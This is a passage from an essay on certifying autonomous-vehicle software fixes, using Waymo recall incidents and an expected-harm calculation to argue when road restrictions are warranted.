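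Restrictions on where and when a car can drive are the easiest fixes to certify. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected deep water on a 40-mile-per-hour road, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. An auditor can check compliance by comparing driving logs with the list of restrictions. The auditor would still need to check whether the list includes every road that floods, but that is much easier than examining a retrained network.

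In practice, regulators accept much more than anyone can certify. They let a new version drive wherever the old one did while the company monitors it, and they step in if the failures continue. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm occurs before the next fix. If a fault causes one incident per million miles, the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and the company needs eight weeks to repair the fault, there will be about 32 incidents. If one incident in 1,000 injures somebody, the expected number of injuries is about 0.03, but if one in ten does, it is about three.

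The gate collisions, 16 of them without an injury, were probably near the harmless end of that range. Cars entering construction zones at speed, with workers on foot, are much closer to the other end. In that case, it would have been better to keep the cars off freeways after May until Waymo could show test results for each common kind of closure.
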